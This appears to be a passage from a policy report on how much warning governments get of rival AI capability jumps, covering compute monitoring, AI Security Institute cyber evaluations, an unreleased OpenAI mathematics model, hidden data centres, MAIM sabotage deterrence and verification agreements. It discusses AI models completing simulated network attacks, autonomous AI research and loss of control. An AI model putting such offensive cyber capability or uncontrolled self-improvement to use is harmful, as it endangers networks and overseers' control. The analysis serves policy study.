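The first figure is far too high because Llama 3.1-405B was unusually inefficient, and the second is somewhat too low because V3 was better than GPT-4. Amodei's view seems more accurate for V3. R1 then added the gain from reasoning, which OpenAI had already demonstrated.

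### GPT-5: a better model from a smaller run

OpenAI had used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model as for the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. A site with 100,000 H100s would take nearly a year to do that much computation if its chips ran as fast as DeepSeek's did when training V3. A government watching for a run of that size would not have seen one before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

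The previous model, GPT-4.5, had shown no sign that the pattern was about to break. It used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, extrapolates from Meta's Llama 3 models and finds that GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as expected for its compute. But Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

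Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to post-training, the stage that follows pre-training. In its illustration, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use new reasoning techniques to get the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, data and time. Its competitors were gaining on it, so it used a smaller model.

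A careful observer could have suspected that the size of the largest training run was a poor guide to the best model. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had already shown how much post-training could improve a model. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year, a rate that would multiply it by about 56 in the two and a half years after GPT-4. Yet most of the best models released in that time had used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

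Total compute was a better guide than the size of the final run, since OpenAI's spending on research compute rose while its final run shrank. An observer who looks at only one site can also undercount the final run. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, so the company trained it across several.

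### Claude Mythos Preview: a jump in one skill

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for the British government. It measures the length of each cybersecurity task by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

AISI estimated in November 2025 that the figure for the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months. The figure would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second, so a government that had planned around the first was already well behind. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

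Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's compute at more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so an observer could reasonably have expected a much better model in 2026. But a chip count doesn't show whether a model will improve more at breaking into networks than at other work.

Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which completed that attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Overhead images would hardly reveal a change between two versions of one model.

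The size of the jump is uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests could not establish its upper limit. The model also started with access to the simulated networks, which had no active defenders. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the old trend or the start of a faster one. Models from two competing companies exceeded the old trend at about the same time, so a general advance seems more likely than a secret method at one company.

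Anthropic gave AISI access to Mythos Preview before deployment, so the British government learned of the model's abilities by testing it. A rival state would probably not offer the same access.

### OpenAI's unreleased mathematician

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model that nobody outside the company could use. The model had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for smooth fluid flow can break down. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. The dates in the table come from Rai (2026), *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, and Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

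| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI or its model did | What outsiders could examine |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | OpenAI began training the model | Nothing |
| 1 September | It set agents to work on the open Millennium problems | Nothing |
| 5 September | The agents solved Navier–Stokes | Nothing |
| 8 September | OpenAI announced the result | A paper and a computer-checkable proof |
| 21 September | It said the model had solved more than 100 open problems | Little beyond the claim |
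| 6 October | It published the 722 manuscripts | The papers, with computer-checkable proofs for some |

Training began only eight days before the Navier–Stokes proof, so a source inside OpenAI who reported the run on its first day would have given eight days' notice. OpenAI presumably started from an existing model, since eight days is very short for training one from scratch. In mid-August it had said publicly that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successes and failures, was on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It is unclear whether that run produced the mathematics model.

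The compute used to solve Navier–Stokes would have been very hard to notice. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can produce about 10¹³ tokens a day, so the agents used about 0.35 per cent of its capacity over those hours. If each token took ten times as much compute as they assume, the share would still have been only 3.5 per cent. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens used in the wider effort would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price.

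The October results needed even less computation per problem. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that most results took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If every attempt used that much, the whole evaluation would have matched 500 people running ChatGPT Pro for a day. Failed attempts may have used more, but even ten times that total would be too small to notice amid OpenAI's ordinary customer usage.

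### How much warning the earlier results gave

Published results gave a better hint than compute. In July 2025 another unreleased OpenAI model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition, although prediction markets had put the chance of an AI doing so that year below 20 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a well-known conjecture by Erdős. In early August it published ten more results, which an internal version of Astra had produced for about $2,000 in tokens. Noam Brown of OpenAI added that Astra had solved no Millennium problems "(yet)", as thezvi records in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The first one was solved about a month later.

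People who followed these results closely foresaw the direction of progress but misjudged its speed. OpenAI said the pace had surprised its mathematicians. After Navier–Stokes, professional forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. On 20 November an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous of them. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on the proof's 17 million lines of code and found every step valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

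Even people with access to a model may not know what it can do. After OpenAI published the ten August results, users got two models that were already on sale, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, to prove one of those results. The models already had this capability, but apparently nobody had asked them the right question.

On 15 August, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University made a breakthrough on Navier–Stokes with help from commercial AI models. OpenAI learned of their progress through a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour was inaccurate, but OpenAI acted on it the same day and had its own proof four days later. It could respond that quickly because it already had the model and the chips. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from the work he had done with its products. OpenAI said nobody had looked at that work, but it could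 not rule out that anonymised data had helped improve its models.

The October papers are weaker evidence of capability than their number suggests. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of an error and revised 14 others, and that only about 42 per cent of the main results had computer-checkable proofs. OpenAI did not name the model or publish its prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says he would treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can reproduce the results with the model.

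Outsiders took two weeks to check a second result. On 26 October OpenAI said a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis, which is half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. A government with only a leaked claim from a rival's laboratory would find checking much harder, because it would not have the proof.

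### A steady index and unsteady skills

During these surprises, overall progress was steady. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Someone who extended that line would have predicted the general level of AI capability better than someone who waited for ever larger training runs.

Combining many tests hides a jump in a few of them. Suppose an index were a plain average of 38 benchmarks that normally rise at the same rate. If progress on two of them tripled for a year, the index would rise about 16.6 points instead of 15, which is only 11 per cent faster. Analysts could easily take that for ordinary variation. The Epoch index uses a more complicated statistical model, but it also combines many tests.

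Dangerous skills can also jump because they require a model to get many things right in a row. If an attack has n steps and the model succeeds at each with probability p, then:

**chance of completing the attack = pⁿ**

For an attack with 32 steps, like the one in AISI's simulation, this gives:

| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
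| 99% | 72% |

A model whose success rate on each step rises steadily from 90 to 98 per cent goes from almost always failing the whole task to completing it about half the time. The newer Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 correspond to 98.4 per cent per step, and GPT-5.5's 3 in 10 to 96.3 per cent. The formula is only a rough guide, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry, but it shows how a dangerous capability can appear suddenly without any breakthrough in method.

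A government could anticipate some of these jumps by testing a model on the separate steps of an attack instead of waiting for one to complete the whole attack. It would need access to the model or one of similar ability. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China has models the public cannot use, so its lag behind the United States may be smaller or larger than published comparisons suggest.

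Governments also worry about more than one skill. If each of ten dangerous skills had a 10 per cent chance of improving faster than its trend in a given year, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be 65 per cent. A government could then expect a surprise in most years without knowing whether it would come in cyberattacks, weapons design or something it had not thought to test.

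## Warning times compared for four kinds of capability jump

A government gets more notice when the rival has more work left at the time outsiders see the first reliable sign. A rival that still has to put up a building may need another year and a half, while one that has already trained its model needs no more time. The warning margin, which is the rival's remaining time minus the government's response time, gives a common measure for both cases.

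The comparison assumes that a government takes either three or twelve months to respond. Three months suits a government that already has a plan and the equipment to carry it out. Twelve months would still be much faster than the American response to the first Soviet atomic bomb.

### Four jumps on one scale

Suppose a rival needs a three-month training run on a site ten times as large as its biggest existing one. Huawei's Horinger campus took 20 months from land clearing to first operation. If analysts identify a similar site as an AI data centre six months after work begins, the rival still has 14 months of building and three months of training ahead. A government that needs 12 months to respond would finish five months before the training run ends.

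A rival that finds a method ten times as efficient can test it and train with it without changing how busy its data centres are. The first sign an outsider could trust is the finished model, which companies often release weeks or months after training. If the delay is two months, even an instant response would come two months after training ended. A state that didn't release its model might give no sign of it until using it, in which case the warning would come even later.

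With inference scaling, the rival already has the model and the chips. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, and the company announced the result three days later. If a rival diverted half its fleet from customers, the customers' complaints would also come after the work had started. The warning time is therefore about zero. A rival that needed many more chips than it owned would have to build more capacity, so the warning time would be closer to that for a new data centre.

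For automated AI research, the capability is a research pace ten times that at the moment of full automation. The central estimate for reaching it was 17 months. Even with the method that Ho and colleagues tested on benchmark scores, outsiders who rely on released models would have only about five of those 17 months left, and a two-month release delay would reduce that to three.

A different model also gives three months. It covers what *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calls the takeoff period, based on milestones from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027. The period starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), capability F rises from 0 to 1 over this period:

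**growth of F per month = θ × 10^F × √(research compute)**

Here θ is a constant that sets the overall speed, and total compute doubles every six months. F reaches one half after about 15 months, and the second half takes about three more, so an observer who recognised the takeoff at the halfway point would have three months left. The two models agree partly by luck, because they have different end points. The second model also includes hardware growth. With a fixed amount of research compute, the same equation gives a takeoff of about 32 months, with the second half taking just under eight.

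The table gives all times in months. A negative margin means that the response finishes after the rival has the capability.

| Case | First external signal | Signal to capability | Margin, 3-month response | Margin, 12-month response | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, larger data centre | Analysts identify the building site | 17 | +14 | +5 | Measured: 20-month build at one site. Estimated: length of a frontier run. Assumed: identification after 6 months, 3-month run |
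| Tenfold algorithmic gain in known data centres | Release of the model | −2 | −5 | −14 | Estimated: release weeks or months after training. Assumed: exactly 2 months |
| Inference scaling on an existing fleet | Published result or slower service | About 0 | −3 | −12 | Measured: 3 days from proof to announcement in one case. Assumed: other rivals act similarly |
| Automated AI research | Released models improve clearly faster | 3 | 0 | −9 | Estimated: 17 months to a tenfold pace, 2.5 to detect a doubling. Assumed: 2-month release delay, no jump in pace at full automation |

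To finish in time, a response can take no longer than the gap between the signal and the capability. Only the new data centre leaves enough time for a 12-month response, and only if the government starts responding when it sees the construction. Companies routinely build large data centres, so the government might wait for evidence of what this one was for, which could use up most of the 17 months.

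### What changes the margins

The next table varies the inputs that seem most uncertain. "Source" means someone inside the laboratory who reports at once and whom the government believes. For the tenfold gain, the rival is assumed to spend a month on tests between the discovery and the training run.

| Case and change | Signal to capability | Margin, 3-month response | Margin, 12-month response |
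|---|---|---|---|
| New data centre; compute needed falls 10-fold a year | 9 | +6 | −3 |
| New data centre; compute needed falls 60-fold a year | 4 | +1 | −8 |
| New data centre; analysts wait for a finished roof | 8 | +5 | −4 |
| Tenfold gain; nine-month run, no source | −2 | −5 | −14 |
| Tenfold gain; three-month run, source | 4 | +1 | −8 |
| Tenfold gain; nine-month run, source | 10 | +7 | −2 |
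| Tenfold gain; one week of extra training, source | 1 | −2 | −11 |
| Inference scaling; source reports the start of the model's training, 8 days before its first big result | 0.3 | −3 | −12 |
| Automated research; source reports full automation | 17 | +14 | +5 |
| Automated research; starts at 8 times today's pace, no source | −2 | −5 | −14 |
| Automated research; starts at 8 times today's pace, source | 2 | −1 | −10 |

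The rate of efficiency gains affects warning time most when the rival is building a new data centre, because its old site may become large enough before the new one is finished. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, an old site that is ten times too small becomes sufficient after ln 10 / ln g years. At 3-fold this takes 25 months, so the new building is still the faster route. At 10-fold it takes 12 months and at 60-fold under seven, both well before the building is ready. Across Barnett's range of 3-fold to 60-fold, the margin for a 12-month response falls from five months to minus eight, though the highest rates may not apply to a capability that nobody has yet reached.

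A longer training run gives more warning only if somebody can recognise it. If the run takes nine months instead of three, a government with an inside source gains six months, but an outsider who can see only that the building is busy gains nothing. If the method improves an existing model with a week of training, even an inside source gives too little notice for a response that takes three months.

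Cutting the response time from 12 months to three adds nine months to every margin. For a tenfold gain with a three-month run, a government would need both the three-month response and a source to finish in time, and would then finish a month early. A slow response may also leave the government facing a greater threat than the one it set out to meet. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) gives a doubling time of five months for AI's cybersecurity capabilities. At that rate, capability grows 1.5-fold during a three-month response and 5.3-fold during a 12-month one.

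Inside information adds the most warning for automated research, at 14 months, but that figure depends on someone recording the right things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies a lack of real-time indicators to warn early of rapid capability gains. It proposes that laboratories keep records similar to those Chan and colleagues suggest. For inference scaling, inside information adds only days of warning, because so little happens between the decision and the result.

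### How likely is a hidden facility to be found?

All of these margins assume that analysts know the rival's sites or notice new ones. The most optimistic published figures on hidden compute come from work on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the project's estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare.

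These figures describe the share of chips that governments could locate, not the chance of finding a particular secret facility. The 98.5 per cent figure also depends on an agreement that provides auditors in chip factories and customer records from the manufacturers. A government monitoring an uncooperative rival would have much less information.

The remaining 1.5 per cent could still be a lot of compute, about 300,000 of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count. (Astral Codex Ten also applies the percentage to China's chips alone, which would make the number far smaller.) According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. But if each chip matched an H100, a method ten times as efficient would let the 300,000 do the work of three million H100s. Epoch AI estimates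 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than four million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

A critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* similarly objected that researchers might find an algorithm so efficient that limits on giant data centres would not be enough. One reader replied that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Another said the plan also tries to slow algorithmic research. The first reply holds for a small laboratory, but a project with 300,000 chips would have plenty of scale by 2025 standards.

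Other researchers rate the chances of detection in words. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart warn that covert data centres may be difficult to detect, but they expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are less confident. They describe six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and they rate whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as having "unclear effectiveness". They include satellite images only as a supplement.

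The disagreement is largely about whether people who know of the site would reveal it. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowing depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. A site with tens of thousands of chips would need builders, electricians and engineers, so it would probably be harder to keep secret than IBM's work on differential cryptanalysis. But a state can select its staff and punish disclosure, so Baker and colleagues' caution seems reasonable.

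Investigators' findings so far give a rough indication of how much compute monitoring can locate. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's public catalogue identified the facilities that house 15 per cent of frontier chips. Epoch AI's more recent figure is 45 per cent of the world's AI compute, which suggests that a catalogue can improve quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten also report that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. They argue that, as violations require less compute, finding hidden facilities will become infeasible before the other parts of enforcing an agreement do.

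Smuggling is another case where investigators probably documented only part of what happened. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds evidence that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted to China by the end of 2025 in violation of American export controls. That is a little under half of its median estimate of the true total, 660,000, and about a fifth of its upper estimate, 1.6 million. Intelligence agencies may have known of more than the public evidence shows.

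There seems to be no published estimate of how soon a search would find a hidden facility. If the chance of finding it is the same each month, p, then:

**chance of finding it within n months = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Suppose that p, the monthly chance of finding a secret site, is 5 per cent, and that the site takes 23 months from groundbreaking to the end of its first training run. The chance of finding it in that time is 69 per cent. If the government needs three months to respond, it must find the site within 20 months, and the chance of doing so is 64 per cent. If it needs 12 months, it has only 11 months to find the site, and the chance falls to 43 per cent. If p is 1 per cent, these last two chances are 18 and 10 per cent. The real value of p is unknown and would depend heavily on the size of the site.

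### Knowing that a rival could, without knowing when

Compute monitoring can give a government a warning of potential, which is evidence that a rival has, or soon will have, enough compute for a jump. A warning of timing is evidence that the jump is under way. Before the Soviet attack on Manchuria in 1945, Japan had a warning of potential but not of timing. Similarly, an observer of Horinger could have followed the growth of Huawei's capacity since 2023 without learning when Huawei might make a breakthrough.

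Estimates of potential can be useful even with fairly large errors. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal purchases and domestic production. Adding the smuggled chips gives 1.5 to 2.8 million, so an analyst who left them out would underestimate China's compute by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, the larger error is equivalent to about nine months of progress, which matters less when the warning comes several years ahead.

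Knowing total compute still reveals little about how it is used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates Chinese surveillance, military-adjacent and industrial AI at 45,000 H100-equivalents, but this is its least certain figure because military use leaves "essentially no public trace".

A warning of potential is useful partly because it helps a government estimate how quickly it may have to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that is six months behind the leader and breaks an agreement to pause AI development. With as much compute as the leader, the follower catches up in 4.4 months, compared with 12 months in the paper's main example. A government that took six months to respond would have time to spare in the 12-month case, but in the 4.4-month case it would be too late even if it learned of the breakout on the first day.

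Knowing a rival's potential also helps analysts judge an alarm. Take the hypothetical system described earlier, which detects 80 per cent of breakthroughs and gives false alarms in 10 per cent of other years. Suppose compute monitoring shows that one rival has enough chips to exploit a breakthrough and another does not, and analysts put their annual chances of a dangerous jump at 10 per cent and 0.5 per cent. An alarm would then have a 47 per cent chance of being real for the first rival and a 4 per cent chance for the second. The government could use its scarce investigators and aircraft to investigate the first.

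But a warning of potential can last for a long time. If a capable rival has a 5 per cent chance of a breakthrough each year, the average wait is 20 years. A government could keep a response plan up to date for that long, but it could hardly keep its networks on emergency footing or its negotiators in crisis talks. Suppose preparation shortens the response from 12 months to three. Averaged over the years, it then saves 5 per cent of nine months, or about two weeks a year, of exposure to a capability the government cannot yet counter. The preparation is worthwhile only if two weeks of such exposure would do more harm than the preparation costs each year.

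## Deterrence and agreements that depend on detecting a rival's progress

Preparing for a breakthrough that may be 20 years away is expensive, so a government may also try to change what its rival does. It can threaten to attack a dangerous AI project, or the two governments can agree to tell each other about their largest projects. The threat works only if the government can recognise such a project before it succeeds, and the agreement works only if the government can detect an undeclared project in time.

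### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a form of deterrence proposed in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They are concerned with superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. A state that alone possessed it might develop weapons its rivals could not counter, and might even be able to disable their nuclear forces. The three expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds. If every state knows this, a bid for dominance becomes much less attractive.

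A state might begin the sabotage by secretly interfering with a rival's training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. The name MAIM refers to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter each other by threatening to retaliate. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival finishes, so it needs to know what the rival is doing much earlier.

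Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier AI projects are vulnerable to attack. They need hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground, and security at most laboratories is lax. This makes a data centre easy to find and attack, but an attacker also needs to know when an attack is justified.

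### Why critics doubt that states would see it coming

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states could easily misjudge each other's AI progress. Chips and data centres are poor proxies for that progress, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter just as much. Progress could also be too fast for intelligence services to follow, and may be spread over many laboratories and sites.

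Arnold considers both false alarms and missed breakthroughs dangerous. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. The United States might then sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation. Or the analysts might miss a powerful new model design, and China would get superintelligence first.

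Spying could reduce these errors, but Arnold warns that it could also worsen the conflict. A spy who can tell how far a laboratory has advanced may also be able to steal its methods, so the laboratory's government may treat monitoring as an attempt to win the race. A state that fears sabotage also has reason to understate its progress.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) focuses on the red line, the point at which a rival's progress would provoke sabotage. For deterrence to work, the rival must have to cross this line to reach the dangerous capability, and the other side must be able to monitor whether it has done so. MIRI doubts that any line in advanced AI development meets both conditions. A rival can approach a line in steps too small to justify an attack. Ordinary work on better programming models also makes AI better at AI research, and engineers can improve a model considerably after training.

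The MAIM proposal suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat isn't credible until a state can monitor the red line, and it would need the inspections to do that.

MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. Developers can return to a saved copy of a model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. MIRI would therefore move the red line to an earlier stage, either advanced chip production or the concentration of compute in data centres, which outsiders can monitor much more easily. But the United States and China already have large AI data centres, so the threat would have to make them give up something they own, which is probably harder than deterring them from building it.

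In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a problem that would remain even with perfect monitoring. A state threatened with sabotage may as well continue its project, since giving it up guarantees the loss that sabotage only might cause, unless the attack would also harm the state in some other way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still be useful if it made the rival choose less dangerous methods or spend heavily on protecting its data centres. That seems right, but these aims are more modest than preventing a bid for dominance.

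### Would autonomous research work as a red line?

Hendrycks and Khoja's red line is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. They consider it the most plausible route to dominance and also a plausible way to lose control of the resulting AI. Another critic, David Abecassis, objected that superintelligence might follow within only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the gap at months to years, which would leave time for sabotage.

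The case for sabotage is reasonable on speed, because sabotage can be much quicker than most other responses. Suppose a government has prepared a cyberattack and needs one month to assess the signal, decide and act. In the main estimate for automated research, outsiders who relied on released models had three months left before research reached ten times its initial pace, so the attack would come two months before that point. But if full automation started at eight times today's pace, the attack would come three months after it.

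The reply is weaker on how a rival would know that research had become fully autonomous. Outsiders can follow the automation of Anthropic's research because the company publishes figures. A secretive laboratory would publish nothing, and it could keep its research from counting as "fully autonomous" by leaving a few minor decisions to people.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not defined "sufficiently destructive", yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, while a government may be unsure whether a rival has begun autonomous research.

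MAIM's proponents accept Arnold's main point that poor visibility could lead states to escalate too early or by mistake. They attribute this danger to the race for superintelligence itself, and say that MAIM would reduce it through talks and inspections. This is a fair reason to prefer MAIM to an unregulated race, but it doesn't answer the objection that states can't see enough for the threat to work, because inspections need the rival's consent. If the rival did consent, MAIM would be much more credible.

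### How doubt about warning creates pressure to strike first

In an example with invented numbers, a government gets an alarm that has a 30 per cent chance of being real, about the same as in the earlier calculation. If the alarm is real and the government does nothing, it loses 100. If it sabotages the project, it stops the project but loses 25 to retaliation, whether or not the alarm was real. It can also wait for clearer evidence and sabotage the project then.

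| Choice | Loss if the alarm is real | Loss if it is false | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, with no chance of clearer evidence in time | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Wait, with a 50 per cent chance of clearer evidence in time | 62.5 | 0 | 19 |
| Sabotage now | 25 | 25 | 25 |

If the government expects no further warning, sabotage has a lower expected loss than waiting, even though the alarm is probably false. If it has an even chance of getting clearer evidence in time, waiting is better. The two options break even when that chance is about 22 per cent. The alarm is equally believable in both cases, so the government leans towards an attack because it doubts it will get a later warning.

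It may also fear that the rival will strike first. If it would lose 50 in a first strike, and waiting offers an even chance of clearer evidence, then waiting becomes worse than sabotage once the chance of a first strike exceeds 20 per cent. The rival can make the same calculation. If each side prepares to attack in case the other does, each will think the other more likely to strike, which Arnold calls a preemptive spiral.

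Doubt about whether sabotage would work, by contrast, favours waiting. If sabotage had only a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project, its expected loss would rise to 40, and waiting would be better even with no further warning. So if MIRI is right that sabotage mostly causes delay, MAIM is a weaker deterrent, but governments also have less reason to attack hastily.

An even chance of clearer evidence may be optimistic. Some senior American officials doubted even the physical proof of the Soviet atomic test, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. The first superintelligence will probably provide no such proof, according to the same essay, and people may recognise it only gradually.

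### Declaring training runs in advance

An agreement could make a timely warning more likely. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, works through a demanding example for the United States and China:

1. Each country declares any training run above an agreed amount of compute before it starts, and lets the other side monitor it.
2. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters keep records that they cannot alter without leaving traces.
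3. A jointly run technical body compares selected records with chip inventories and other evidence, and asks for access to a site if they don't match.
4. The two countries agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on the consequences, such as tighter inspections or the loss of market access.

Each side gives up only the chance to surprise the other with a large training run, and neither has to limit its AI development. Daley therefore considers this bargain weaker than a cap on capability, but still useful.

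Such an agreement is worth having only if it detects violations in time. If it detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, Daley writes, it "provides information, not a warning". If inspectors read a site's records every three months, a three-month run that began just after one reading could be over by the next. If they read the records every week, they could discover it with about 12 weeks left. Daley therefore wants continuous reporting during training and a quick way to challenge suspicious activity.

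A rival that declared every large training run could still make a surprise advance. A more efficient method could bring an important run below the threshold, and inference scaling needs no new training run. Daley acknowledges both problems. He argues that governments can monitor training compute in the near term, but expects them to change what they monitor as the technology develops.

### What monitoring reveals besides compliance

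To confirm that a training run stayed below the threshold, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. They could learn from the same records how quickly the country can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. They might also learn how a leading laboratory organises its training.

Daley compares two older arms control problems. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and look different from civilian buildings, so satellites can count them without revealing much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting it may expose valuable commercial processes. An AI data centre is as easy to find as a silo, but the work inside is as hard to classify as a fermenter's.

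Better analysis helps inspectors detect violations, but also helps them extract secrets from the data they collect. They can store the data and analyse it years later with stronger AI. A country that fears this will share less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Its rival then asks for more access, and the fear of spying grows. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

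Daley's main remedy is to build monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from all other information, and to let the inspected country check what left the site. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of that other information in six narrow tasks, but nobody knows whether these methods would work against a hostile state.

Technology can't determine how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither government derived its number from the science. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

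### Why a leader might refuse

A country that expects to reach a decisive advantage first has little reason to tell its rival when to speed up. Daley thinks a reciprocal warning agreement is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent and a surprise would seriously harm both. MAIM is designed for the opposite case, in which the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the rest. The agreement that would help MAIM most is therefore hardest to reach in the case MAIM is designed for.

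Each country also suspects that limits would favour the other. An essay from the American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China is behind in several critical areas and would gain if everyone else slowed down. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says Beijing tends to see American proposals for limits as a trap, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Daley's example avoids part of this problem because it sets no cap, but the risk of spying remains.

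### The US–China incident channel

At the first formal talks, in Switzerland in 2024, American officials wanted to discuss the loss of control over AI, but the Chinese delegation turned the conversation to export controls. That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the spring of 2026, shared alarm over Claude Mythos Preview revived discussion of an emergency channel.

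In September 2026, after a summit in the United States, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the technology "super intelligence" and promised the next exchange by November, while Beijing called it AI and promised the exchange in November.

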